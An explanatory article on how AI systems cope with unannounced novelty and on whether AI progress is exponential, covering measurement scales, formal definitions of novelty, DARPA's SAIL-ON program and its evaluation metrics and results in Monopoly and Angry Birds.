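# How well AI systems handle novelty and change, and whether AI progress is exponential

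## What exponential progress means, and what counts as novelty

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the growth in what AI systems can do as exponential. Strictly, this means that some measured quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Separate research studies how AI systems cope with novelty, meaning a change in a task or its surroundings that lies outside the system's training and its designers' assumptions. Both subjects depend on measurement, and both terms have looser meanings in everyday use.

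### Growth curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each period: 10, 20, 30, 40. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor: 10, 20, 40, 80. The time it takes to double is its doubling time, which stays constant as long as growth is exponential. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has doubling time T, then after a time t it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period, though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Savings at 2% annual interest grow exponentially but take 35 years to double. A quantity that grows linearly can stay ahead of an exponential one for a long time, but the exponential one always overtakes it eventually.

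Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log N(t) = log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2, the equation of a straight line. That is why charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth flattens out on such a chart, and faster-than-exponential growth bends upward because its doubling time keeps shrinking. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 120 months. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so such a trend has to break before then.

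Plain exponential trends break too, usually because something runs short. The standard description is the S-shaped or logistic curve:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the pace, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the quantity reaches half its ceiling and growth switches from speeding up to slowing down. Long before then, the curve is almost exactly exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of what it was at the start, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. Early data therefore fit exponential and logistic curves about equally well, even though only the logistic curve levels off.

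### Scales of measurement

All these shapes require a vertical axis with meaningful units. An ordinal scale only puts values in order. An interval scale also has units of equal size, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense.

A student who scores 80 out of 100 on an exam probably knows the subject better than one who scores 40, but that doesn't mean she knows twice as much, or that going from 40 to 50 takes as much learning as going from 80 to 90. Although she gave twice as many right answers, the marks are only an ordinal measure of knowledge, meaning they rank students without measuring how far apart they are. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because the scale's zero is the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so temperatures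 in kelvin can be compared as ratios. The two temperatures are 283 and 293 kelvin, a rise of about 3.5%.

People usually overlook how much claims about AI progress assume about the measurement scale. The claim that progress sped up this year compares the sizes of two gains, so it requires an interval scale, while the claim that ability doubled requires a ratio scale. If a score is only ordinal, any rescaling that preserves the order is equally valid, and rescaling can turn a straight line into an exponential curve or the reverse.

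An invented example shows how easily this happens. Four AI models, released a year apart, can handle tasks that take a skilled person up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours respectively. (A later section covers the time horizon, a real measure of this kind.) A laboratory tests all four models on 100 tasks, with 20 in each of five length bands: up to 1 hour, 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 to 16. Each model solves every task within its limit and none beyond it. A second laboratory also writes 100 tasks, but spaces their lengths evenly from zero to 16 hours.

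| Model | Longest task it can handle | Score, 20 tasks per band | Score, lengths evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 hour | 20 | 6 |
| Year 2 | 2 hours | 40 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 4 hours | 60 | 25 |
| Year 4 | 8 hours | 80 | 50 |

The length of the tasks the models can complete, measured in hours, doubles every year. Their scores on the first laboratory's test look linear, rising 20 points a year. Both measurements are correct, because the score is 20 plus 20 times the base-2 logarithm of the hours, so each doubling adds 20 points. The rise is linear because the test's makers chose to write as many tasks of 4 to 8 hours as tasks of under 1 hour. On the second laboratory's test, the same models' scores roughly double each year.

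A fifth model that manages 16 hours and a sixth that manages 32 hours would get full marks on both tests, so progress would seem to have stopped. Researchers call it saturation when the best systems score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them.

Whether AI progress is exponential depends on which quantity is measured. Hours form a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that task length has doubled. But a model that handles 8-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that handles 4-hour tasks.

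### What counts as novelty

Whether something is novel depends on the model of the world it is compared with. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) whose model puts the maximum range of missiles at 50 km. A missile that flies 51 km is strictly novel to that agent, though the difference would hardly matter. In the paper's simulated mission, a larger increase in the range of the enemy's missiles does matter, because an agent directing fighter jets keeps sending aircraft on the old plan and loses them one after another.

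DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a program called SAIL-ON on how AI systems handle novelty. According to *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a test of physical reasoning, the program counted a situation as novel if it violated an assumption, stated or unstated, that the agent made about its environment. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the designer's assumptions. Its chess examples include a board that gains columns and captured pieces that return to the game after a delay. An open world is a setting where such changes can happen without warning, whereas chess under its usual rules is a closed world.

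Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turned the idea into a formula. A state of the world w′ is novel if

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over every w in E

E is the record of everything the system has experienced, D measures how dissimilar two states are for the task at hand, and δ is a threshold. A state is novel if even its closest match in past experience is too different from it. The main difficulty is choosing D. Their example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Each attempt starts from a slightly different position, which nobody would call novelty. So they define D by applying the same push in both worlds from the same observed position and comparing the results. Two attempts under the same physics then have a dissimilarity of zero, while a change in the strength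 of the push gives a positive number. Someone still has to pick D and δ, so what counts as novel is partly a matter of judgement.

The formula helps to separate novelty from the unseen items in an ordinary test, where developers hold back part of their data and check the finished system on it. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of an image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many similar ones. The classifier can handle "known unknowns", which are fresh samples from a familiar source. Novelty here requires situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet takes the developer's knowledge into account because a developer who knows what is coming can build in the answer, making an inflexible system look flexible.

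*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the joint probability of a system's inputs and the correct labels. Much drift is slow, as when machinery wears out or a patient ages, and some recurs, like holiday shopping. Developers can expect these changes and keep updating their models, whereas novelty comes suddenly and without warning. The two overlap, though, because Khan and Sadaoui also recognise sudden drift. One of their examples is the shift in consumer behaviour caused by COVID-19, which would be novel to a sales-forecasting model built in 2019.

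Random noise, unlike both, does not last. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers from drift, and Khan and Sadaoui require the new pattern to hold steady for some time. Boult and colleagues use the term "faux novelty" for false alarms, as when a transmission glitch makes a familiar scene look new although nothing in the world has changed. A glitch and a real change may look identical at the first odd reading. A system that waits for more evidence will raise fewer false alarms but react later.

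### Adaptation, resilience and retraining

Researchers split the response to novelty into detection (noticing that something has changed), characterization (describing what changed) and accommodation (regaining performance). A good score after a change does not prove that a system has done any of these. Boult and colleagues built a CartPole agent that simulates each possible push one step ahead and picks the better one, using fixed values for gravity and the other physical constants. When they altered gravity or the length of the pole, the agent balanced just as well as before, even though its simulations still used the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did worsen its performance, because the force changed which push was better.

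This is resilience, meaning that performance holds up without adaptation because the method never depended on what changed. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a software platform for such experiments, gives another example. Flipping the layout of a room is novelty to an agent that navigates by an assumed floor plan, but perhaps not to one that senses the walls with LiDAR, a laser rangefinder. A user may not care which kind of agent is at work, but the resilient agent's score is no evidence that it can adapt. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues want systems to go beyond resilience and, like the immune system, get better at handling adverse events by going through them.

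An agent's score can stay the same even when the agent has failed to adapt to a change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained agents in a small grid world where stepping on lava ended the attempt. He then made the lava safe, which opened a shortcut to the goal. An agent could keep to its old route and score as well as before. Agents trained with some learning methods found the shortcut and beat their earlier results, while agents trained with others never found it.

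It also matters whether a system adapts by itself or its developers retrain it. Holder and colleagues describe self-driving cars as improving through a cycle in which large numbers of vehicles collect data, developers retrain the model, and a new version goes out. The fleet gets better at dealing with surprises, but the car that met the surprise did not solve it by itself. Research on open worlds requires the system to recognise the change and recover by itself, in real time and with little experience. Balloch similarly rules out both revealing a new task in advance and allowing a period of further training on it, whereas most work on transferring skills to new tasks permits one or the other.

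### Where the two questions meet

Trends in AI progress are measured from test results, and most tests consist of familiar kinds of task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how well success on such tasks carries over to altered versions of them. The tasks required an AI agent to type commands into a computer terminal. For each task, the researchers found an assumption behind a successful solution, such as that a certain folder accepts new files, and made it false. They left the instructions and grading as they were and did not tell the agent about the change. They kept an altered task only if the old reference solution failed and a revised one worked.

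On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones. The ranking also changed. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks, 94.5% to 92.7%, but lost to it on the altered ones, 61.9% to 74.7%. Noticing the change was often easier than adapting to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Each altered task had a single, fairly simple change, and was kept only if GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once, which probably inflates that model's score. The reversal between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 does not depend on this selection.

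The same study shows that the two abilities can grow at different rates. After further training on ordinary terminal tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 36.3% to 56.9% on familiar tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. A chart of only the familiar scores would show excellent progress, but the gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 46.

Training on altered tasks helps to a limited extent. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 tasks, half of them altered, its score on altered tasks it had never seen rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%, with no loss on familiar ones. But the same automated process had produced both the training alterations and the unseen ones, which brought the unseen ones much closer to what *On the Measure of Intelligence* calls known unknowns. On altered tasks from a different collection, the same training raised the score only from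 2.7% to 5.0% at best.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzles meant to be new to every test-taker, believes that its first two tests lost their novelty in this way. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the secret puzzles resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, it cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt never mentioned it. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on the format, but it is unknown how much of its score came from that training. The foundation leaves open whether the training was deliberate.

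Rising scores on a test of novelty can mean that systems adapt better or that the test has become familiar. To tell which, researchers need changes that neither the systems nor their developers could have prepared for, so the people who design the changes must work separately from those who build the systems.

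## How DARPA's SAIL-ON program tested AI on unannounced change

### Why DARPA began the program

DARPA announced SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, in February 2019. The announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), contrasts AI's mastery of chess and Go, where the rules stay fixed, with the unfamiliar terrain, shifting weather and unexpected enemy actions that soldiers face. Ted Senator, the program's manager, asked what a chess program would do if the board grew in the middle of a game, or if rooks began to move like bishops. He wanted systems that could detect, characterize and accommodate such a change, then update their model of the world.

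The usual remedy in 2019 was more data. Senator pointed out that self-driving cars had learned about rare events from tens of millions of miles of driving, on roads with known rules. Collecting similar data for military vehicles travelling off-road through hostile territory was impractical. A month later, DARPA invited research proposals in *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), which also criticises older methods. Expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, were brittle and expensive to keep up to date. Researchers had designed case-based reasoning to adapt old solutions to new problems, but in practice it mostly retrieved similar old cases. Even the Go program AlphaGo Zero and the poker program Libratus had trained on huge numbers of games whose rules never changed.

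Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, stated the task more exactly. An agent starts with enough expertise to perform acceptably in some range of environments. Sudden, unannounced changes then make it perform worse, and it gets only limited experience of the new conditions. It must determine when the changes happened and what revised expertise would restore acceptable performance.

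Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that strays into a region with strong currents, distorted sonar echoes and kelp that fouls its propellers. To cope, it needs four components:

- A performance element pursues the mission using what the vehicle already knows.
- A monitoring element compares events with expectations and notices, for instance, that the vehicle keeps veering to the right.
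- A diagnostic element proposes causes, such as a cross-current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them.
- A repair element corrects the piece of knowledge at fault and leaves the rest alone.

Langley prefers repair to relearning everything because he assumes that a change leaves most of the environment unchanged and lasts long enough to be worth learning about. A system could in principle relearn the whole task through reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. But this tends to need millions of runs, more than a vehicle with kelp in its propellers will get.

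### The firewall between testers and designers

DARPA's call for proposals also criticised researchers for often inventing the novelty used to test their own systems. If a team has built a Monopoly agent that keeps a running record of dice rolls, it will think of testing the agent with loaded dice more readily than with altered rents. Even if the team is honest, the agent will then look more adaptable than it is. Holder and colleagues argue that such experiments misrepresent what an agent can do in an open world, and that the resulting systems often fail in real use. They do not estimate the size of the overstatement, but the mechanism is plausible.

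SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023, therefore had six evaluation teams build the test domains and the software that introduced changes into them, and ten other teams design the agents. A firewall kept the changes secret from the designers. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor to any one of them. DARPA planned three phases lasting 18, 12 and 12 months, and also planned for a government team to check the results independently and run a final military test.

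Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe how this worked for Monopoly. The evaluators published one novelty generator for practice and kept another, with a library of about 45 to 50 changes, secret for the evaluations. DARPA had asked for generators with unpredictable output rather than long lists of prepared situations. The Monopoly library was closer to such a list, although some changes could vary at random. For example, the number of dice could be chosen at random between three and five before each game.

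The firewall kept secret only which change would come in a trial and when. Agent teams knew the general types of change because DARPA had asked them and the evaluators to revise the list of types together. The evaluators also occasionally released small sets of changes they had already used, to help the teams improve before the next round. The test procedure assumed that agents knew to expect exactly one change per trial, a warning that systems in everyday use don't get.

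Kejriwal and Thomas also relied on the teams' good faith. An agent might have detected a change from an odd detail in the game's data format, without understanding the game, and the teams were expected not to exploit such clues. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify, but they consider it essential for this kind of research.

### Eight types of change

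SAIL-ON sorted changes by the part of the world they affect. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final list with examples from chess.

| Type | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other participants that have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The behaviour of another agent | The opponent takes more time per move |
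| Relations | Fixed relationships between several things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment | Conditions that don't depend on any particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What another agent is trying to achieve | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
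| Events | Changes that no agent's action directly causes | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

The program called this list a novelty hierarchy. The name is historical, and the types need not form any order, according to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023). Early versions did rank the types tentatively. Langley hypothesized from a nine-type version that agents would recover more easily from changes to object categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. By the time of the military test, Chadwick and colleagues were warning that a higher number on the list did not mean a harder change.

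Evaluators usually made easy, medium and hard versions of each change instead. For the simulated fighter-jet mission, Chadwick and colleagues proposed drawing the range of enemy missiles from three normal distributions (bell curves) centred on 50, 55 and 60 km. These labels describe the size of the change, but a bigger change isn't always harder to handle. The CartPole agent in the previous section, for example, balanced its pole equally well under quite different values of gravity.

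The types of change were also less distinct than they appear in the table. Chadwick and colleagues classify a missile launcher that becomes mobile under "actions", but one that becomes mobile and moves towards the jet under "interactions". Molineaux and colleagues report that the definitions were worded loosely, so different groups applied different standards, which makes results harder to compare by type.

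Their solution was to write the rules of a domain in a formal language and treat each novelty as a series of edits to that description. Some edits change how the world behaves, and others change how the software creates starting situations or scores performance. Each type of novelty then has a logical test. An edit to the effects of an action is an interaction novelty if the effect matters to the task and involves at least two entities. Replacing the calculation that scores performance is a goal novelty. In CartPole, adding an event that tilts the pole every 20 units of time, regardless of anyone's actions, is an environment novelty.

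### Two ways to define novelty

Under this approach, a novelty is a difference between two environments, regardless of which agents are in them. The formula by Boult and colleagues in the previous section instead compares the present state of the world with a record of past experience. Molineaux and colleagues object that this prevents fair comparisons, because two agents with different histories never face quite the same novelty. Boult and colleagues, in turn, object that any theory that generates novelties must be incomplete, because listing the possible worlds and the permitted edits between them defines a closed world.

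Both objections seem right, but they matter for different purposes. An evaluator has to give every agent the same test, and a list of edits makes that possible. The list can be closed without spoiling the test, as long as the agents' designers can't see it. But a good score is weak evidence of how an agent would handle changes that can't be written in the evaluator's language.

Boult and colleagues also distinguish three places where novelty can arise. In world novelty, the world differs enough from past experience. In observation novelty, the information reaching the agent differs, and in agent novelty, the agent treats the situation as new. One kind can occur without another. For example, if CartPole contained a second cart that the agent couldn't see and that never affected the first, a change to that cart would be an imperceptible world novelty. If the agent fails to register a change,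 the novelty is "ignored", which may do no harm.

To separate changes that matter from those that don't, the framework uses regret:

regret = loss from the agent's action − loss from the best possible action

In CartPole, the loss is 1 if the pole or cart goes outside its permitted range at the next step, and 0 otherwise. Researchers can take an agent that was optimal in the old world and measure its regret in the new one. Adapting could improve the agent's performance if the regret is positive, but is unnecessary if the regret is zero.

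The regret a change causes can depend on whether it is calculated with full knowledge of the world or only with what the agent can observe. For example, an invisible pendulum might hang above the pole and occasionally knock it over. Someone who knows where the pendulum is could choose a better push, while an agent that sees only the cart and pole may already be making the best choice it can. Boult and colleagues call a change a nuisance novelty when the two calculations disagree significantly, and they advise evaluators to avoid such changes or allow for them in the scoring. Otherwise an agent could lose marks for failing to react to something it couldn't know about.

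The framework is a template, so each domain needs its own definitions of dissimilarity and regret. In a later book from the program's Novelty Working Group, Boult and colleagues worked these out for CartPole in two and three dimensions, image classification, handwriting recognition, text, and Monopoly.

### The test domains

Most of the program's test domains were games. Besides Monopoly and CartPole, agents played Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds to destroy pigs, and versions of the building game Minecraft and the shooting game Doom. In these interactive domains, an agent's actions affect what happens next, so it can test a suspected change by trying something out. The perceptual domains were image recognition and activity recognition (identifying what people are doing in videos), where the system receives feedback on its answers but can't act on the world. By the end of the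 program, each agent had to handle all eight types of change in three domains and in the military one.

A small change to Monopoly can alter how an agent should play. A player must own every property of a colour before building houses on any of them, and Boardwalk and Park Place form a pair. In one of Kejriwal and Thomas's examples, Boardwalk turns lime green, a colour found nowhere else on the board. Boardwalk and Park Place are then each in a group of their own, so an agent that understands the rule should start building as soon as it owns either one. But if both properties turn lime green, they remain a pair and the agent can play exactly as before.

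### One trial, step by step

Kejriwal and Thomas describe a trial of 40 games. The agent, already trained on ordinary Monopoly, plays against three opponents that follow fixed strategies. The first nine games are ordinary and show how often it normally wins. From the tenth game on, every game contains the same change, such as the lime-green Boardwalk, or the same source of random variation, such as the varying number of dice. The agent's developers don't know when the switch will come, and its timing varies a little between trials.

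The agent must start coping immediately, without going offline to retrain. It must also signal once it is confident that something has changed. A new colour on the board is easy to detect, but a die that has become loaded is harder because the agent can only discover it from the pattern of many rolls.

Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe a general version of the test for any domain. The agent attempts each problem once, in a fixed order, and reports its estimated probability that a change has occurred. A probability above a threshold counts as a detection. The agent is compared with a baseline, a strong system with no machinery for novelty. Agents may learn during a trial, but the evaluators reset them before the next one. SAIL-ON therefore tested recovery from one change at a time. DARPA's separate Lifelong Learning Machines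 program, covered in a later section, studied how systems keep old skills while learning new ones.

Chance affects any single trial, and the evaluators ran many. If an agent wins half its games in the long run, its win rate over nine games has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so nine games are a poor measure of how well it normally plays. The trials varied in length. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), which presents one of the Monopoly agents, describes trials of 100 games. Each trial in Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds experiment had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 altered ones, and they ran 50 trials for each of 18 changes.

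### Measuring detection

SAIL-ON used three measures of detection:

- The share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent raises the alarm after the change and never before it.
- The delay, which is the average number of altered instances that pass before the alarm. An instance is one game, level or image, and only correctly detected trials count.
- The share of trials with a false positive, meaning at least one alarm before the change.

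In the remaining trials, the agent never raised the alarm at all.

Pinto and colleagues explain why accuracy, a more familiar measure, is misleading. Accuracy is the share of levels that the agent correctly labels as changed or unchanged. With 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 altered ones, an agent that labeled every level as changed would be right on 83% to 91% of them without having detected anything.

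In an experiment with two Angry Birds agents, the one with the higher accuracy score detected its change less reliably. Agent A scored 19% for accuracy on one change, and Agent B scored 14% on another. But A never correctly detected its change and raised false alarms in 12% of trials. B correctly detected its change in 54% of trials with no false alarms, although it needed 53 altered levels on average to do so.

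The delay leaves out missed changes, so it has to be read alongside the share of correctly detected trials. An agent that notices a change only in the few trials where it is obvious may look faster than one that notices it nearly every time. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer the agent that detects more changes, even if it is slower, because it can still become faster.

### Measuring recovery

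Holder and colleagues give two formulas for how well an agent performs after a change. The first is novelty reaction performance (NRP):

NRP = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

The second is performance task improvement (PTI):

PTI = agent's performance after / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

In an invented example, the baseline wins 80% of its games before a change and 30% afterwards, while the agent under test wins 60% afterwards. The agent's NRP is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so it performs at three quarters of the baseline's level before the change. Its PTI is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67, which means it wins twice as often as the baseline after the change. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the two were equally good after the change.

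The formulas measure different things, because some changes make a task harder for everyone and others make it easier. Pinto and colleagues call these hazards and bonuses. On one hazard in Angry Birds, Agent B scored 0.12 on an earlier version of NRP, in which 0.5 meant matching the baseline's old level. Over the last ten levels, though, its share of the combined score, calculated in the same way as PTI, was 0.74. It had done far better than the baseline, but the change had made high scores impossible. With a bonus, an agent may get a good NRP without adapting at all.

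Neither formula includes the tested agent's own performance before the change. In the invented example, the agent would get the same NRP and PTI whether its win rate had fallen from 95% to 60% or had been 60% all along. For Monopoly, Kejriwal and Thomas avoided this problem by also reporting the percentage change in each agent's own win rate.

Both formulas also require performance to be measured on a ratio scale, with a true zero. Win rates qualify, but if a game gave every player 50 points for taking part, those points would pull PTI towards 0.5 without any change in how well anyone played. If the baseline scores zero after a change, any agent with a positive score gets a perfect PTI of 1.

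To see whether agents improved with experience, SAIL-ON also calculated NRP for the first 10% of instances after the change, and PTI for the first and last 10%. Continuing the invented example, suppose 100 games follow the change and the baseline wins 30% throughout. One agent starts at the baseline's level and improves, while another wins 60% from the beginning.

| | Agent that improves | Agent that stays level |
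|---|---|---|
| Win rate, all 100 games | 60% | 60% |
| Win rate, first 10 games | 30% | 60% |
| Win rate, last 10 games | 72% | 60% |
| NRP, all games | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PTI, all games | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| NRP, first 10 games | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| PTI, first 10 games | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| PTI, last 10 games | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The two agents have identical overall scores, but the first clearly improved after the change. It would probably be the better choice for a long mission, and the second for a short one. The second agent may have adapted within a game or two, or it may simply be resilient. Its scores can't show which, but examining its internal model might.

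## What the SAIL-ON systems could do, and what the program could not measure

SAIL-ON's results are spread across papers on particular agents and games. Two of the most informative sets come from Monopoly, where agents from rival teams took the same test, and Angry Birds, where researchers also tested people.

### Results in Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* reports an early evaluation by independent testers. Each trial had 100 games against three baseline players, with one hidden change partway through.

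The paper's agent looks only one move ahead, because a deeper search would have to cover too many combinations of dice rolls, cards, trades and auctions within the testers' limit of three hours per game. The agent first discards moves that risk bankruptcy. It then scores the position after each remaining move by adding up four amounts: the value of its unmortgaged property, the net rent it expects over the next five turns, the net rent it expects over five trips round the board, and the value of the best colour group it could complete.

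The agent copes with many changes because these sums use numbers that it keeps up to date. For example, it halves the value of a colour group for each property it lacks. If it owns one property in a group of three, it counts a quarter of the group's potential rent. If a change shrinks the group to two, it counts half. It also re-estimates the odds for each die after new rolls, so it can adjust to loaded dice.

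The evaluation used three categories of change. Class novelties added new kinds of property or action, attribute novelties changed values such as rents and mortgage rates, and representation novelties moved properties around the board or between colour groups.

| Change | Detected by the agent | Detected by best competitor | Games won by the agent | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
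| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

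The agent won more games than its best competitor in eight of the nine categories. It also played ordinary Monopoly better, so part of its lead had nothing to do with novelty. The detection figures appear to be based on only 20 to 30 trials per category, so gaps of 10 or 15 percentage points between them could easily be chance.

The agent did poorly on hard class novelties. It won 29% of games, barely above the 25% that four equally good players would each average. The testers kept the details secret, so the agent's builders could not say what went wrong. The agent probably struggled because its formula had no place for a new kind of property or action, whereas a new rent is just a different number in the formula.

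Some changes raised the agent's win rate, possibly because they hurt its opponents, which followed fixed strategies, more than they hurt the agent. The 94% win rate after medium attribute novelties may therefore be due as much to the opponents' fixed strategies as to the agent's ability to adapt.

### Results in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* combined each of eight changes, one for each SAIL-ON type, with each of five physical scenarios, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. The researchers designed every altered level so that the change affected its solution. Eleven agents played 40 trials of each combination, and each trial had up to 40 ordinary levels followed by 40 altered ones. The 47 human volunteers, none of them experienced players, got at most four ordinary levels and then four altered ones.

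Three agents used strategies their developers had written by hand, seven were learning agents, and one shot at random. The learning agents had an advantage over people because they had trained on ordinary levels of the same design and the testers told them when the change began.

The table gives success rates late in the trial, over the last 20 altered levels for agents and the last two for people.

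| Change | People | Best learning agent | Best hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% | 5% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 63% | 8% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% | 30% |
| The slingshot moves to the right-hand side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity is upside down | 92% | 1% | 0% |
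| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 54% | 9% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% | 13% |

Adaptation made a large difference where it worked. One learning agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how good each possible action is. When the agent stopped learning before the fan appeared, it solved 6% of the late levels. Ordinary further training raised this to 21%, and a component built for open-world learning raised it to 73%.

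Scores in the two worst rows are low because the adaptive agents aimed with a trajectory calculator that the researchers had supplied for normal conditions, and the agents could not correct it. With gravity upside down, the random agent scored highest of any agent, at 3%. People solved nearly all of these levels.

On the magnetic objects, two learning agents eventually beat people, but they were still behind after four altered levels, which is as many as people played. People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first altered level. The best hand-built agent detected it in about 45%.

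### Repairing a model or learning a new skill

In 2025 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue with papers from three of SAIL-ON's agent teams. Two of the teams' agents, HYDRA and one by Goel and colleagues, worked in Polycraft, a version of Minecraft. *NovelCraft* (2022) describes the standard Polycraft task, building a pogo stick from materials such as wood and rubber. The task requires a plan of about 60 actions. If some trees stop giving rubber, the agent has to change several steps of the plan.

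HYDRA, by Mohan and colleagues, plans with a model of the world and compares what happens with the model's predictions. When they differ, it looks for changes to the model that would explain the difference. In CartPole, for instance, it might raise the model's value for gravity until the simulated pole falls as fast as the real one. Coltrane, the third team's agent, also revises its model, looking for the smallest change that fits the evidence. It then searches for a better strategy under the revised model, according to Holder and colleagues.

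The agent by Goel and colleagues also starts from a plan and reacts when its expectations fail, but it combines symbolic planning with reinforcement learning and computer vision. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) presents another such hybrid and shows why learning helps. In one of its tests, the agent cannot use the crafting table because it is on fire. The planner's knowledge may contain no concept of fire, so there would be nothing in that knowledge to repair. But the agent's lower-level sensors detect whether the fire is burning, and the agent can learn by trial and error to get past the blocked step before returning to its plan.

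Repairing a model takes little experience but only works for changes the model can already represent, while learning can handle more kinds of change but usually takes more attempts. Both kinds of agent must also decide how many surprises to wait for before adapting. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) starts adapting when the same learned rule fails twice in a row. That is sensible in a world with strict rules, but a Monopoly agent that reacted to two unlikely dice rolls would constantly raise false alarms.

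### Coping without noticing

Langley's design, described in the previous section, runs from monitoring through diagnosis to repair. SAIL-ON's results fit this sequence poorly. Holder and colleagues conclude that good performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, because some agents were resilient to the change. The Monopoly agent detected 48% of the hard class novelties and won 29% of those games, but it won 82% of the games with hard representation novelties after detecting only 32% of them.

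In *NovPhy*, too, when the air current got stronger in the simplest scenario, human players did equally well whether or not they had noticed. But in some other combinations of scenario and change, players who noticed later did worse. An agent that uses moves to detect a change also has fewer left for winning.

In the final phase, agents had to describe each change in an agreed language based on the eight types. Holder and colleagues found that this ability did not significantly improve adaptation either. A likely reason is that the labels are too general, since an agent can't work out where to aim the next bird just from knowing that a change is an "interaction novelty".

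Interactive and perceptual domains also turned out to require different abilities, so an average score over both would mix the two. An Angry Birds agent can choose a shot to gain information, whereas an image classifier shown an unknown species needs someone to supply its name.

### The search for a measure of difficulty

SAIL-ON's evaluators labelled changes easy, medium or hard, but the labels often failed to predict the results. The Monopoly agent won more games after hard representation novelties than after easy ones. Holder and colleagues report that the program found no clear set of factors that determines a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

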